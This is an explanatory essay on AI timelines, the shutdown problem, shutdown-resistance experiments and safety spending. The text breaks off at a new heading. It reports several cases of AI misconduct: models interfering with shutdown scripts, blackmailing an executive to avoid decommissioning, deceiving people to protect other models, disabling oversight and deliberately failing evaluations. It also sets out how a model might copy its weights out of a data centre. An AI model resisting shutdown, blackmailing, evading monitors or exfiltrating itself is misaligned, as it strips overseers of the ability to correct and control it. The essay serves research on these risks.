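Kokotajlo has a better record than most. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that by 2025 it read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. This is a good reason to take his view of the direction of events seriously, but a weaker reason to trust his dates. At the start of 2026 he forecast automated coding for late 2029, and by November he expected automated research, a harder milestone, in 2027. It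 is sensible to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but a shift of two years or more in less than one year shows how uncertain the earlier date was.

METR's estimate surprised some forecasters in November partly because they had discounted what the companies told them. Mowshowitz argues that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since the companies had been saying much the same thing. Anthropic's financial interest was a good reason to want outside evidence, but it wasn't evidence that the company's figure was wrong.

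The latest forecasts also share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues, Patel, and Cotra all rely on METR's heavily redacted assessment of one company. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up mainly because it benefited late from reasoning models, all of these forecasts should move to later dates.

The record therefore gives little reason to trust a forecast to within a year, but it doesn't justify ignoring the early dates. Even Erdil, who argued for multi-decade timelines in 2025, gives substantial odds to an explosion before 2029. Mowshowitz concludes that a good plan allows for something decisive happening in 2027 and still works if nothing does.

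## Whether an off-switch would hold

Nobody can predict the start of an intelligence explosion to within a year, so people may have to stop one that has already begun. In 1951 Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Modern equivalents range from ending one agent's task to cutting the electricity to a data centre. These measures could fail because the system resists, or because the people in charge notice too late, lack the authority to act or have too much to lose by stopping.

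### Why most goals favour survival

The usual argument that a capable system would resist being switched off is that staying on helps it achieve many different goals, even if it has no survival instinct. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so staying on serves the goal, and so does keeping people away from the switch. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to prove theorems or make money. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a general form, known as "instrumental convergence", in 2012. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Bostrom's version, which holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is the standard example.

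Thorstad points out that an aim can be useful for one of an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it overall. A system might have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and these could outweigh the benefits of staying on. The argument that a system would resist shutdown also has to cover the cases that matter most, in which continuing to run would lead to a catastrophe. A catastrophe would defeat many goals. For example, a system that makes money by serving customers could not do so if no customers were left.

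Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, two AI safety researchers, tried to make the argument precise. An agent might, for example, face a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can either shut down or move to one of ten states that it could keep returning to. For any set of values that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the value of being off with the value of one of those ten states makes the agent prefer to stay on, if it cares enough about the distant future. Each set of values that favours shutdown therefore has ten counterparts that favour survival. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the odds are roughly ten to one against shutdown.

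Thorstad rejects the "equally likely" step. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't be undecided about stealing an unattended albino snake, and AI models also carry lessons from training into new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier theorem of this kind, on the grounds that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about how it will behave under its actual values.

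These objections seem right, but they make safety depend on what training has instilled, which developers can't yet check reliably. The argument from survival does establish that a system could resist being switched off without being programmed to, because an ordinary goal can give it a reason.

### The Off-Switch Game

A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off-switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows this with a simple model. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

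Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −15 to the person, with equal odds.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | ½ × 10 − ½ × 15 = −2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who always judges correctly | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, a robot does at least as well by waiting for the person's decision as by acting without asking or switching itself off, because the person allows good actions and blocks bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

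The result depends on the robot being unsure and the person being a good judge. Suppose the robot is 98% confident that the action is good, and the person makes the wrong decision a tenth of the time:

- Acting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 15 = 9.5.
- Waiting is worth 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 15 = 8.79.

The robot now does better by ignoring the person. With these payoffs and this error rate, it stops deferring once it is about 93% confident. Sometimes people would want a robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off-switch within the toddler's reach.

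An intelligence explosion would probably make the system less likely to defer, because it would become more confident and people would become worse judges of research they no longer follow. Better tools for checking AI's work would help. If the person erred only once in a hundred decisions, waiting would be worth about 9.70 and the robot would defer again.

The more serious problem is that a system can be confident and wrong about what people want. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that is told to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and has to learn what that involves. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it doesn't consider that its instructions might be a mistake. The game also assumes that developers can make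 a system care about what is good for people, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

### Building a system that doesn't mind stopping

A more direct approach is to reward a system for shutting down whenever someone presses its button. Soares and colleagues show why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose normal work is worth 100 to the system and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The system can change that chance to 10% or 90%, for example by deceiving people, but it loses 5 by doing so. The table shows the expected value of each option, with the best in bold.

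| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | **87** | 23 |
| 100 | **100** | 95 | 95 |
| 200 | 150 | 105 | **185** |

A system tries to keep its shutdown button from being pressed if the reward for shutdown is too low, and tries to get it pressed if the reward is too high, possibly by deliberately doing harm. It leaves the button alone only when that reward equals the one it expects from continuing to work, and the two must stay equal as its prospects change. Even then, a system that is indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

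In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that the difficulty is more general. Agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Thornley also finds that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the button. This is a problem for automated research, because a company wants a system that will work for months towards a distant result.

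Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out what happens when people ask a system to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing could be dangerous, so a system that cares about the consequences should revise its plans. The reply works only for systems that already care about people's wishes or wellbeing, as the dog presumably does. Thorstad thinks this is a modest requirement, since a system can fall well short of perfect alignment and still heed an urgent warning that it is about to cause a catastrophe. That may be true of today's models, which learn from a great deal of human writing about what people value, but it is harder to be sure about systems trained by other AI systems.

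Some researchers are trying to remove the incentive instead. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) train models to do as well as they can in whatever time they have, without preferring a longer run to a shorter one. They tested language models on problems where the model could give something up to influence when it shut down. Compared with conventional training, their method reduced the share of answers in which the model did so by 5 to 20 percentage points. That is encouraging, but the models still sometimes tried to influence the timing. Thorstad adds that a system with no preference for longer runs will sometimes stop when continuing would have been much more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason not to adopt the method.

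*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the reverse, an AI whose final goal is to shut down. People would keep the off-button out of its reach and get useful work from it in the meantime. If it became capable enough to escape their control, it would use that ability to switch itself off. Such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, although the proposal's defenders consider this less serious than Soares and colleagues do. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a related design by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer protects people only if developers stop building stronger AI in response to the shutdown.

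Recursive self-improvement makes all these designs harder to rely on. Soares and colleagues require a system to build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, because one disobedient successor would defeat the purpose. A modern AI model doesn't automatically pass on its attitude to shutdown, since its successor may come from a new training run with different data. If each generation had a 99% chance of preserving the property, it would have an 82% chance of surviving twenty generations and a 61% chance of surviving fifty. People can test each new system and reject the failures, so the real odds may be much better. But an intelligence explosion would leave less time for testing, and a system that had lost the property might be helping to design the tests.

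### What models do when told they will shut down

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has run the best-known experiments on shutdown since 2025. A model works through maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will trigger a shutdown script. The model can either comply or interfere with the script and carry on. Perez reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models.

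According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not told to allow it. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, concludes that the model was mostly confused about which instruction took priority. It had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. The model stopped resisting shutdown once the researchers told it that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply.

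| What the model was told | Grok 4: resisted (Palisade) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: did not comply at once (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 88–95% (range for three models) | 93% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% | 16% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% | not tested |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 2% | 0% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | not tested | 0% |

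The columns aren't strictly comparable. Palisade counted only runs in which the model got round the shutdown, while Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance, including a harmless look at the files. In both, though, clearer instructions produced much less resistance. Gemini also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the task.

Many of the runs may be weak evidence about real shutdowns, because Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This happened in a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and didn't comply. Gemini failed to comply in fewer runs after a warning, but the same possibility came up in 89% of those.

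A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that unclear instructions and instrumental convergence are compatible explanations. A system that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves as instrumental convergence predicts, even if it has no survival drive. The objection seems correct. The experiments provide little evidence that models value their own survival, but they show that an ordinary task can be enough to make a model interfere with its off-switch. In these tests, a clear instruction could override the task. The commenter expects longer training on ambitious tasks to strengthen instrumental reasoning, and doubts that developers can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

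The wording and position of an instruction also affect whether models comply, in ways that are hard to predict. Perez reports that most models were more likely to resist when Palisade moved the instruction into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to outrank anything a user types. Jordan News' *Study Reveals Some AI Models Resist Shutdown* reports that the models Palisade tested also resisted more when told they would never run again. Gemini complied despite a similar threat, but it had the clearer instructions.

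An Anthropic study put models under more pressure. Models working for a fictional company learned that an executive planned to decommission them, and they had access to compromising information about the executive. Leading models resorted to blackmail in 79% to 96% of runs. The scenario left them few other ways to avoid shutdown, and nobody knows how often anything similar happens in real use. In a test built from realistic, harmless situations, models misbehaved to avoid shutdown at a rate of about 16%, compared with 26% to save effort.

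Models may also protect one another. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes an April study by researchers at two University of California campuses, in which seven leading models received orders that would shut down another AI system. The models sometimes disobeyed, and *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they used deception to do so. These were also simulations, but the result matters for companies that use AI to supervise AI, because they need to know that both models will cooperate if one has to switch off the other.

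### Who can stop a running system

When a model refuses to stop, it has only produced text. Perez, a law professor, points out that this text has no effect until ordinary software carries it out. If a model writes a command to delete its shutdown script, the command works only if the surrounding program has permission to do so. People can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection regardless of what the model writes. Palisade's models could interfere with their off-switch because the test gave them access to it.

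This is the best practical reason to expect that people can stop today's systems. It applies only while the system cannot access the controls, which is harder to ensure when AI agents write and maintain a company's software. Attackers also target safety controls. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

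A company can withdraw a model from the public quickly when it has to. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. According to one news report, it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full public access returned on 1 July. But withdrawing a product doesn't necessarily stop a company from using the same model internally, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

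Stopping a system is much harder when nobody knows whose it is. In the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own systems.

The authority to shut down an AI system is also divided. A developer can withdraw a model, a cloud company can cut off access to its computers, and a customer can disconnect an agent from its accounts, but Perez finds that none of them can stop everything alone. In the United States, the government used export controls against Anthropic because no law specifically lets it halt a running AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports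 that, under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. OpenAI was earning about $55 million a day at the end of 2025, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine.

Perez also studied 1,213 reported cases of harm from AI and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, fraud and biased decisions mostly continued because nobody had clear authority to intervene. With robots, vehicles and AI agents, people more often lacked a technical means of stopping them. A database of harms leaves out most cases in which someone acted early enough to prevent any harm, so the 80% isn't the failure rate of off-switches in general. Two AI models classified the cases, which could also introduce errors.

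Making the switch easier to use also makes it easier for the wrong person to use. In one documented case, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave up its administrator's powers because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A rival company or foreign government could exploit an off-switch that worked for anyone who sounded convincing.

People who depend on an AI system are reluctant to switch it off, even when the switch works. Perez compares AI agents to chemical plants, which operators have to shut down in a particular order because an abrupt stop can cause an explosion. An AI system that handles payments or manages a power grid might likewise do less damage running badly for an hour than stopping in the middle of a task. A stop also doesn't undo messages already sent or jobs already scheduled on other machines. Companies can reduce the harm from a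 shutdown by keeping a way to do the work without AI, but spare staff and duplicate systems are expensive, and companies automate largely to avoid such expenses.

Competition makes stopping even harder. If AI research were moving at ten times today's pace, a company that stopped for a month would let its competitors make what is now ten months of progress. Its managers might have to weigh ambiguous evidence of danger against very clear evidence of what the company would lose by stopping. An agreement that rivals would pause too could change that calculation.

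### Cutting the power

Sceptics answer most of these worries by arguing that people can cut the power. AI runs on chips that need electricity, in data centres that are enormous buildings with known owners and addresses. However intelligent a program becomes, it can't run on a machine without power. If the software controls fail, people can open the circuit breakers, and a language model can't physically close them again.

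The sceptics are right that people could switch off a system that runs in one place, if they know it is dangerous and agree to stop it. Data centres have batteries and backup generators, so cutting the outside power supply isn't enough, but staff can disconnect those as well. This should count heavily against stories in which an AI becomes unstoppable simply by becoming very intelligent.

An off-switch is much less reassuring if the system has copied itself elsewhere. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep operating outside their owners' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, developers have already caught AI models trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the switch.

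A model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's control would face large obstacles. A model with ten trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up ten terabytes and would take about 22 hours to send at one gigabit per second. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic should notice. The copy would also need dozens of high-end chips to run at a useful speed, and someone would have to pay for them or fail to notice their use. But smaller models are easier to move and hide, and better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of ability. People can also spread a model themselves, and once a developer has published its weights, nobody can recall every copy.

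If copies of an AI system were running in many countries, people could still in principle turn off every large data centre in the world. That would also cut off hospitals, banks and communications, so governments would probably do it only when the danger was obvious. A system capable enough to plan ahead would have a reason to hide the danger. In tests, models have disabled oversight software and denied it afterwards, and have deliberately failed evaluations of their abilities. Cutting the power would do the least damage early on, when the system is still in one place, but that is also when the case for doing it is weakest. An intelligence explosion would leave less time to decide.

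People also hesitate when the danger is plain. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but pilots do so only about 3% of the time. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. AI companies could prepare similarly by deciding in advance who may stop a system and on what evidence, and by practising. They still could not rely on the problem being visible to anyone nearby, as it was on the escalator.

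## What is spent on safety compared with capability

Designing an off-switch, testing whether a model will interfere with it and rehearsing its use all take people, computing power and money. Many critics think AI companies devote nearly all of these resources to capability, meaning work that enables AI systems to do more, and almost none to safety. They often express the imbalance as a ratio. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts capability spending at 200 to 1,200 times safety spending, while *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a website about AI risk, puts it at 100 to 150 times. Both acknowledge that the ratio depends on which spending is counted.

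These ratios overstate the imbalance within research itself. Safety usually accounts for a few per cent of research staff, research computing power or published papers, so the ratio there is in the tens rather than the hundreds.

### How the large ratios arise

*Safety Spending at Scale* compares more than $100 billion a year of capability investment with $700 million to $1.25 billion of safety spending, which gives a ratio of between 80 and 143. It also puts current safety spending at about $500 million. *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling*, from the same website, gives $500 million as philanthropic safety spending alone and compares it with more than $300 billion of industry spending in 2025, a ratio of 600. The ratios from this one website therefore range from 80 to 600.

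Estimates of the ratio of capability to safety spending vary mostly because the capability figure often includes the whole industry's spending on data centres. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $650 billion of combined capital spending for the year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of a May meeting of researchers, estimates that this year's AI investment will exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, or roughly $400 billion. If safety gets $1 billion, the ratio is about 650 to 1 using the first figure and about 400 to 1 using the second.

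The estimate of safety spending isn't much more reliable. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that venture capitalists have put about $268 million into safety start-ups, and that government funding for safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen public bodies began paying for research. The claim about government funding is hard to reconcile with $500 million a year of philanthropy. The UK AI Security Institute, probably the best-funded government body of its kind, had a budget of around £66 million a year in 2025. Six institutes of that size would only just reach $500 million, and most are much smaller. Either the philanthropic estimate is too high or the two counts cover different things.

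Grant totals also leave out what companies spend on their own safety research. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces only about $1 million in grants to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although it is one of the most active areas of safety research. Presumably much of its funding comes from the budgets of AI companies and universities.

### Chips and salaries

One objection to these ratios is that they compare spending on chips with spending on salaries. Capital spending buys buildings and machines that last for years, and much of it has little to do with developing more capable AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research and customers combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Safety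 research mostly needs people, so spending on it would look tiny beside spending on data centres even if it employed as many researchers as capability work.

How small safety work looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of how many people at the leading companies work on safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. That is one safety worker for every 28 other employees. If each of the 373 cost $1 million a year, they would cost $373 million in total. Capital spending of $650 billion is about 1,700 times that, a ratio sixty times larger than the one for headcount.

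A company's research budget is a better comparison. Epoch AI, drawing on figures reported by The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. Of that, $4.1 billion went to compute for research and development, $2.7 billion to compute for serving customers, and $2.9 billion to salaries and everything else. Even at a company that does little besides AI, research compute was less than half of spending.

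The objection rules out using the ratios in the hundreds to measure research effort, but it doesn't apply to the 3.4%, which compares people with people. It also doesn't show that safety researchers have all the chips they need, and at OpenAI they apparently didn't.

### Counting safety researchers

Even headcounts vary widely by source. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. It lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, whereas Mentat reports that Olson counted about 200 safety staff there. OpenAI may have hired some in the months between the two estimates, but the thirteenfold gap must come mainly from different definitions of safety staff.

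The lower figure includes only teams working full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability. The author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what they call an intuitive guess. Commenters thought the estimates of 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind were too low. One noticed that the author's updates had repeatedly raised the estimates for past years, which suggests the present total is also too low, perhaps by a third to a half.

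The UK AI Security Institute has 75 people on this list, 50 of them technical, which is more than any company has. The equivalent American body has ten. A government institute can therefore make up a large part of the field on a budget that would be very small for an AI company.

The number of technical safety researchers has grown by about 21% a year. One commenter estimated that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year. If both estimates are right and the rates hold, safety's share of researchers will fall by roughly 7–14% a year.

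A falling share isn't necessarily a disaster. In a reply to another commenter, the author argued that a few thousand talented people can sometimes solve a major technical problem. The example was the Human Genome Project, which needed only about 3,000 researchers, according to ChatGPT. But the comparison is limited, because genome researchers knew what a finished genome would look like, and the genome didn't change as they worked.

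Headcounts also leave out safety work that software does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic monitors AI agents inside the company. Automated checks flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for a closer look, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. Software does most of this work, but counting it as thousands of reviewers would assume that it judges as well as people do.

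### One week of Anthropic's compute

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Everything else used about 16 times as much. Research led by AI used about 12% of the total, though the two categories may overlap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it.

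One week is a short sample, and a large training run could lower safety's share that week without anyone doing less safety research. Anthropic also points out, as IT之家 reports, that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't directly measure effort. For example, a researcher can spend a month designing a test that takes an hour to run.

But this point will get weaker as AI does more of the research. Automated researchers run on chips, so a company that gives safety 6% of its compute also limits how many automated safety researchers it can have. Safety could previously get a small share of the compute and still get a large share of the thinking, but that may soon stop being true.

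The 6% figure also casts doubt on the estimates for the whole field. If Anthropic had given safety the same share in 2025, its safety work would have used about $250 million of compute, excluding salaries. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates safety spending for the entire world at $700 million to $1.25 billion, so Anthropic's compute alone would have been about a fifth to a third of the total. Either the worldwide estimate leaves out much of what companies spend, or Anthropic's share was lower in 2025.

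### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It said this work would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work.

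*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. Managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips, and the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Their account is still fairly strong evidence, since all six agreed about the shortfall and Leike had written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". They disagreed about when the shortage began. Most thought things got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had been short of chips from the start.

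*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share of computing power at 1–2%, often on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years and still been on schedule.

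The promise covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute tripled every year, it could keep the promise while devoting only about 2% of the total to safety after two years and 0.7% after three.

In 2024, OpenAI disputed that it had promised the compute to the Superalignment team, saying it had committed it to AI safety in general over several years. This makes the promise much easier to keep, because OpenAI can then count any work in the company that it classifies as safety.

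### Papers

Published research is the easiest measure to check. It is also the source of another figure often cited in public debate, that safety makes up only 2% of AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported this figure in April 2024, using data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* then extended the count to the end of 2023 and found about 45,000 safety articles since 2018. The yearly number had more than quadrupled, but safety's share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole had grown too.

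The share is somewhat higher in ETO's newer data. ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, which is 21% of the world total, and 261,681 American articles on AI overall, which is 14% of the world total. That works out to about 56,000 safety articles and nearly 1.9 million AI articles worldwide, so safety makes up about 3% of AI articles. The share is 4.5% in the United States and 1.5% in China. These counts cover only articles in English, so they could miss a good deal of Chinese work.

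The Observatory's *How we define AI safety* defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes research on biased credit scores and image classifiers that fail in fog, as well as on systems that deceive their developers. Someone worried about an intelligence explosion would count far fewer papers as safety research.

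*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which counts fairness, ethics and most reliability work separately. An AI model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 and classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though one of the three conferences had not yet taken place that year.

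This count is the best evidence that safety research is catching up. Accepted papers of all kinds increased about fourfold over the period, while safety papers went from 9 to 999. However, most of the increase came from researchers with no link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Some of these newcomers may be doing excellent work, while others may be using the "safety" label because it now helps papers about language models get accepted. The count also excludes reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

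Published papers reveal very little about how much AI companies spend on safety compared with capability. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and finds that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A commenter pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. Another objected that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Leaving out this capability research makes safety's share look larger than it is.

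### Whether teaching a model to follow instructions counts

The largest disagreement over what counts as safety spending is about the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, often by having people rate its answers. This training makes a model much easier to sell, but researchers developed some of the methods as alignment research, because a system that does what people ask is a step towards an aligned one.

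There is a reasonable case for counting instruction training as safety spending. In the shutdown experiments, clear instructions stopped most of the resistance, and they worked because developers had trained the models to follow instructions. The case against is that a company would do this training even if nobody there worried about safety. The training also does little to detect a model that behaves well only when it expects a test. If the ratio is meant to show how much companies spend because of the danger, it should exclude most instruction training.

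Whether alignment training counts as safety research makes little difference to safety's share of papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies 457 of its safety papers as "alignment training", and removing them lowers the share from 4.2% to 3.4%. The share falls to 0.6% if safety includes only the 315 papers about overseeing AI systems, controlling or monitoring them, detecting deception, or testing for dangerous abilities. These subjects bear most directly on whether people could supervise automated AI research. At the other extreme, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12.5%.

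The share of compute spent on safety can depend heavily on what counts as safety work. Anthropic's 6% is too small to include all its post-training, if Genewein and colleagues are right that post-training now uses as much computation as pretraining. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the company's remaining research compute goes on teaching models to follow instructions. Counting that as safety work would raise the share from 6% to 29.5%, an almost fivefold increase, without any new experiments.

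| What counts as safety | Safety's share | Everything else, per unit of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers on oversight, control, monitoring, deception and dangerous abilities | 0.6% | 176 |
| All safety papers at the same conferences, without alignment training | 3.4% | 29 |
| The same, with alignment training | 4.2% | 23 |
| Generative AI papers on safety and reliability | 12.5% | 7 |
| Anthropic's research compute, by its own estimate | 6% | 16 |
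| The same, if a quarter of the rest also counts | 29.5% | 2.4 |

### The call for a third

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, noted that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

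No leading company appears to have adopted the one-third target. Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its compute more than fivefold to reach it. A third of the $4.1 billion it spent on research compute in 2025 would have been about $1.4 billion, more than the highest worldwide estimate in *Safety Spending at Scale*. The Superalignment team evidently could have used more compute than it got, but it is harder to say whether the field as a whole could make good use of five times as much.

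The table also shows a weakness in setting a target for the share. A company could get most of the way to a third by counting its post-training as safety spending, and it would have a defensible argument for doing so. A serious target would need a definition of safety spending that someone outside the company applies.

*The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* describes a calculation by the economist Charles Jones. He finds that even a purely selfish person should be willing to give up 1–15% of their income to fund research that makes AI less likely to kill them. The best amount roughly doubles if the person cares slightly about others. One per cent of American national income is about $300 billion a year, far more than a third of Anthropic's research budget. The calculation depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much research can reduce the risk, and nobody knows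 either. It also doesn't cover how a government could spend $300 billion on a field of about 1,100 people. Still, anyone who thinks the danger is substantial and research can reduce it would find the present spending of perhaps $1 billion hard to defend.

The Singapore Consensus has the less demanding aim of keeping investment in safety research in pace with advances in capability. Even that would be a large change. According to its executive summary, revenue from frontier models grew by more than 400% in a year, while the number of technical safety researchers grew by about 21%.

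### What companies don't disclose

No leading company appears to publish how much money it spends on safety. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* guesses that OpenAI spends $200–400 million, or 1–3% of its costs, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic's accounts became easier to examine in October 2026, when the company filed the documents for its stock-market listing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). American accounting rules require companies to report their research and development costs, but not to list safety separately. Google's figures are even less clear, because its parent company's capital spending also pays for search, YouTube and cloud services.

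Outsiders also don't know how much compute safety teams request and are refused, which would be more informative than the share they receive. A 6% share may be enough for one team but far too little for another that needs 20%. The public learned about the refusals at OpenAI only because people took a risk by talking to a reporter.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like its compute estimate. The evaluators could check whether the figure for 13–20 July was typical, and whether the company changes its definition of safety work from year to year.

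## Whether company thresholds and laws are ready

Somebody has to act on what safety teams find, however much money and computing power those teams get. The plans for doing so are mostly in AI companies' safety frameworks, policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its own threshold, so its case is the best test so far of whether such a plan works.

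### What would trigger a response

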